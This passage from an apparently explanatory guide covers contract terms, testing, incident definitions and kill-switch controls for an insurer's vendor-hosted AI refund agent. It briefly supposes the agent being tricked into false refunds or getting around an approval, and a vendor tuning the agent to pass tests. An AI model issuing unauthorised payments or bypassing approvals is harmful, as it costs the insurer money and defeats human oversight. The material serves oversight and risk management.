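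Agencies must secure the right to test the system regularly. They must use their own test data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see, and the vendor must give them enough access and time to run the tests. The contract can't stop an agency from sharing the results internally. It must also include protections against vendor lock-in and permanently bar the vendor from training commercially available models on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent.

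Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should also only consider requiring notice of new features. These optional terms may be the most valuable in the memorandum for a buyer worried about unannounced changes.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has gone further with a clause on large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking, so the wording, which has already changed a good deal, may change again. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a March draft banned AI components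 from outside the United States, but GSA dropped the ban after criticism from industry.

GSA's AI contracting clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the agency is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Private buyers can use the clause's deadlines as a starting point. Most of them appear in Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the seven-day deadline appears in Law Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

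| Event | When the contractor must give notice |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as a new language model | 30 calendar days before |
| Change that degrades performance or weakens guardrails | 7 calendar days after the contractor identifies it |
| The model's provider retires the model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
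| Incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. Agent A pays 4,000 refunds a month, or about 930 in seven days. If an update made its refunds too generous on 1 March and the vendor noticed on 22 March, the vendor could give notice on 29 March and still meet the seven-day deadline. Agent A would have paid roughly 3,700 refunds by then.

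### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Most of its duties for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, concern high-risk systems. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and monitor how they work. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

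The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Agent A only answers questions and pays refunds, which aren't on the list, so it is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if someone later let it quote prices for health insurance. An insurer that changes a system's purpose this way can also take on the heavier duties of a provider under Article 25. The contract should therefore state what Agent A is for, and the insurer's staff should need permission to use it for anything else.

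People who chat with Agent A must also be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 makes the provider responsible for this, but the insurer controls the web page around the chat and shouldn't hide the provider's notice.

The Act originally applied the high-risk duties in Annex III from August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so the insurer's lawyers should take the date from the current text of the Act, not from an older compliance guide. An insurer with a possible high-risk use should add a contract term early that requires the vendor to supply logs, because it needs them to keep its own records.

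### Seven clauses for Agent A

| Clause | What it could require | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Named agent and version | The service is the refund agent, with the model, instructions, tools and settings in Schedule 1 | The vendor's certificate may cover another agent or an old version |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice before any change to Schedule 1, with both versions available for testing | Quarterly tests miss what happens between them |
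| Hooks and receipts | Each refund waits for the insurer's policy service, and the insurer gets a signed record of the decision | The insurer can't install a gateway or read the vendor's logs |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected leak or unauthorised payment | Payment records don't show who read the chats |
| Right to test | 1,000 test conversations a quarter on the live service, with invented policyholders | The vendor's totals don't show how often false refunds succeed |
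| Subprocessors | A list of every company that handles the chats, and 30 days' notice of additions | An audit of the vendor may leave out its suppliers |
| Exit | Export of chats, settings and receipts in an open format, then deletion with written proof | Certificates don't cover what happens to one customer's data afterwards |

Schedule 1 has to be precise. It should identify a single release, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, because "a leading language model" would let the vendor switch models at will. Vendors that want to keep their instructions to the model secret could still give the insurer a fingerprint of the instructions and report whenever it changes.

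#### Time to test a new model

GSA's contractors must use reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The overlap lets a buyer check whether the replacement works, which isn't possible from a retirement notice alone. Law Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers but points out that "reasonable efforts" is no guarantee.

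The vendor often doesn't control the date. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire the Sonnet model named above on 30 November, 61 days later. Suppose Agent A ran on it. If the vendor used the five business days that GSA allows, the insurer would learn of the retirement about a week after the announcement, with 54 days left. If the vendor then needed 24 days to adapt the agent to the successor, 30 days would remain for testing, or 12 if it needed six weeks.

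The insurer could ask for a fallback instead of a firmer promise. If the insurer hasn't had its 30 days, refunds would stay off until it finished testing, and it would pay a lower fee in the meantime. This would give the vendor a reason to start adapting early without requiring it to control Anthropic's schedule.

Vendors can also withdraw test tools. According to Law Zava, OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the same date, 30 November. If the insurer kept its test conversations in a plain file on its own system, it would still have them after the dashboard closed.

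#### Tests on the live service

The right to test should cover the service as policyholders get it, because a demonstration on a separate copy might use different settings. GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the deployed system and requires contractors to make best efforts to supply the tools.

Vought's rule about hiding the test data is hard to follow with a hosted agent, because every test conversation passes through the vendor's servers. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on those conversations, and the testers should write some new ones for each round, to keep the vendor from tuning the agent to the test.

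#### Records and a way to stop

Federal buyers get a summary of the steps the system records, such as its retrieval sources and actions. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that contractors must offer this summary through an API, together with an administrative audit trail. The summary doesn't explain the model's reasoning. If the vendor's software never records which policy record Agent A looked up, the summary won't include that either. The insurer should ask for the summary of one refund during the pilot and check what is missing.

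Mondaq notes that GSA's final definition of the model's outputs leaves out metadata and logs. A private buyer could easily copy this omission by accident, and rights to own and export "data" may then not cover the records an investigator would want most. The insurer's contract should explicitly name receipts, logs and approval records.

GSA also requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A buyer and vendor could easily disagree about what that wording requires. The insurer could instead use terms that a tester can check before anyone signs. For example, the contract could say that the insurer's own administrator can pause refunds at any hour without calling the vendor, and that the pause takes effect within one minute.

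#### What counts as an incident

GSA's 72-hour deadline applies to incidents that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If someone persuades Agent A to issue 300 false refunds without any data leaking, the vendor could argue that no incident has happened. The insurer's definition of an incident should include unauthorised payments and messages, and any case where the agent gets around an approval.

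GSA's earlier June draft of the clause had a broader trigger that included incidents at third parties handling government data. GSA narrowed it, which partly spared contractors from reporting events that affected no government data. The insurer might prefer a trigger in between that requires notice of any incident at a supplier that has its policyholders' chats, even if the supplier isn't yet sure whose chats are involved.

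#### Suppliers behind the vendor

A subprocessor is a company that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf. Agent A might have one that runs the language model, one that stores the chats, and one that searches the logs for errors. GSA requires its contractors to check subcontractors that handle government data before hiring them, and to pass the relevant duties on to them. Contractors may rely on the subcontractors' own attestations and audit reports for the check, so a federal buyer may still receive separate documents about systems that nobody tested together.

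The list is useful to the insurer mainly because the insurer can compare it with the certificates. If the vendor's SOC 2 report leaves out the company that stores the chats, the insurer can find that company on the list and request its report.

#### Leaving

At the end of a GSA contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including fine-tuned model weights, caches, backups and search indexes, and document the deletion. Ordinary deletion forms may mention only uploaded files, so the insurer should see the form before signing.

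The insurer should export the records and check that its own staff can open them and verify the signatures before asking the vendor to delete its copies. A policyholder may dispute a refund a year after the vendor has gone, and deleting the records too early would destroy the evidence.

#### If the vendor says no

GSA's clause overrides the vendor's commercial terms. A mid-sized insurer has far less power, but it can insist that the signed contract prevails over the terms on the vendor's website, which the vendor can change after signing.

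The insurer will probably have to give up some of the seven clauses, and which ones depends on what it can do for itself. A firm refund limit in its own payment API partly makes up for a missing hook, and its nightly conversations partly make up for slow notice of changes. The insurer can't detect a leak at a subprocessor itself, so it should hold out longest for incident notice and the list of suppliers. If the vendor refuses those as well, the insurer could look for another vendor or keep sensitive chats away from Agent A.

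### What a contract can't do

Suppose the company that stores Agent A's chats leaves them open on the internet for a weekend. The insurer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the storage company. If each contract allows 72 hours to pass on the news, the insurer may not hear for six days, or nine if there is one more company in the chain. By then strangers may have copied messages in which policyholders mention their illnesses, and the insurer can't use a contract term to get them back.

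Compensation has limits too. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If the insurer pays $100,000 a year and the leak costs it $400,000, such a cap leaves it to bear $300,000 itself, even if the vendor admits fault. Likewise, a promise that nobody will ever trick Agent A can settle who pays for a false refund, but it doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

The better way to protect data is to send less of it. The insurer could give Agent A the policy number, premium and renewal date, and leave medical notes in its own systems. It could also have the chat window warn people not to describe their health, and require the vendor to delete chats after 30 days. If Agent A handles 20,000 chats a month, a leak would expose about 20,000 chats, compared with 720,000 if the vendor kept them for three years.

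### After the signature

The buyer needs someone to act on what the vendor sends under the contract. A 30-day notice is useless if it goes only to a purchasing officer who has since left, so notices should go to a shared mailbox and to the agent's named owner.

Several events should make the insurer look at Agent A again:

- The vendor announces a change to Schedule 1, or the fingerprint changes without an announcement.
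- The nightly conversations produce a wrong refund or a wrong refusal.
- The vendor or one of its suppliers reports an incident.
- A certificate expires, or its new scope no longer includes the refund agent.
- The vendor adds a subprocessor.
- Staff want to use the agent for something new.

Few of these call for a full pilot. For a new subprocessor, a look at contracts and audit reports is enough.

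Vought advises agencies to decide in advance, where practical, what would make them stop using a system. By doing this, the insurer avoids an argument during an incident. Suppose the pilot found that one dishonest request in 100 gets a refund, and the insurer accepted that rate because the refunds are small. The insurer sends the system ten dishonest test requests each night.

Chance of at least one false refund in a night: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

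Chance of two or more: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

One false refund will turn up about every tenth night even if nothing has changed, so it should lead only to a second round of tests. Two in the same night would happen by chance less than twice a year, so the insurer could reasonably set its payment API to stop Agent A's refunds when that happens and have a person investigate in the morning.

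Federal officials disagree on how much human oversight AI agents need. At an October event reported in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies with fewer staff could keep someone involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal said the employees responsible for an agent need a kill switch.

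For the insurer, the two officials' positions are compatible if it treats reducing permissions differently from widening them. Wrongly stopping a refund delays a policyholder's money by a day or two, but the insurer may never recover a refund it wrongly allows. So any claims supervisor or security analyst on duty, as well as software, should be able to cut Agent A's limit or switch refunds off without asking for permission. Turning refunds back on should require both Agent A's owner and a second person, after they have seen new test results.

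The vendor may also reduce Agent A's permissions in an emergency, but should need the insurer's written consent to widen them. Otherwise an update could add a new tool that is already switched on. Agent A's account shouldn't be able to open the settings page, just as Agent B's account shouldn't have access to its gateway's policies.

The person on duty also needs a way to stop refunds. If that can only be done through the vendor's website, and the login belongs to someone on holiday, the person on duty has authority they can't use. The insurer should also be able to stop refunds without the vendor, by revoking the key Agent A uses to call the payment API, and the night shift should practise this on a test account twice a year.
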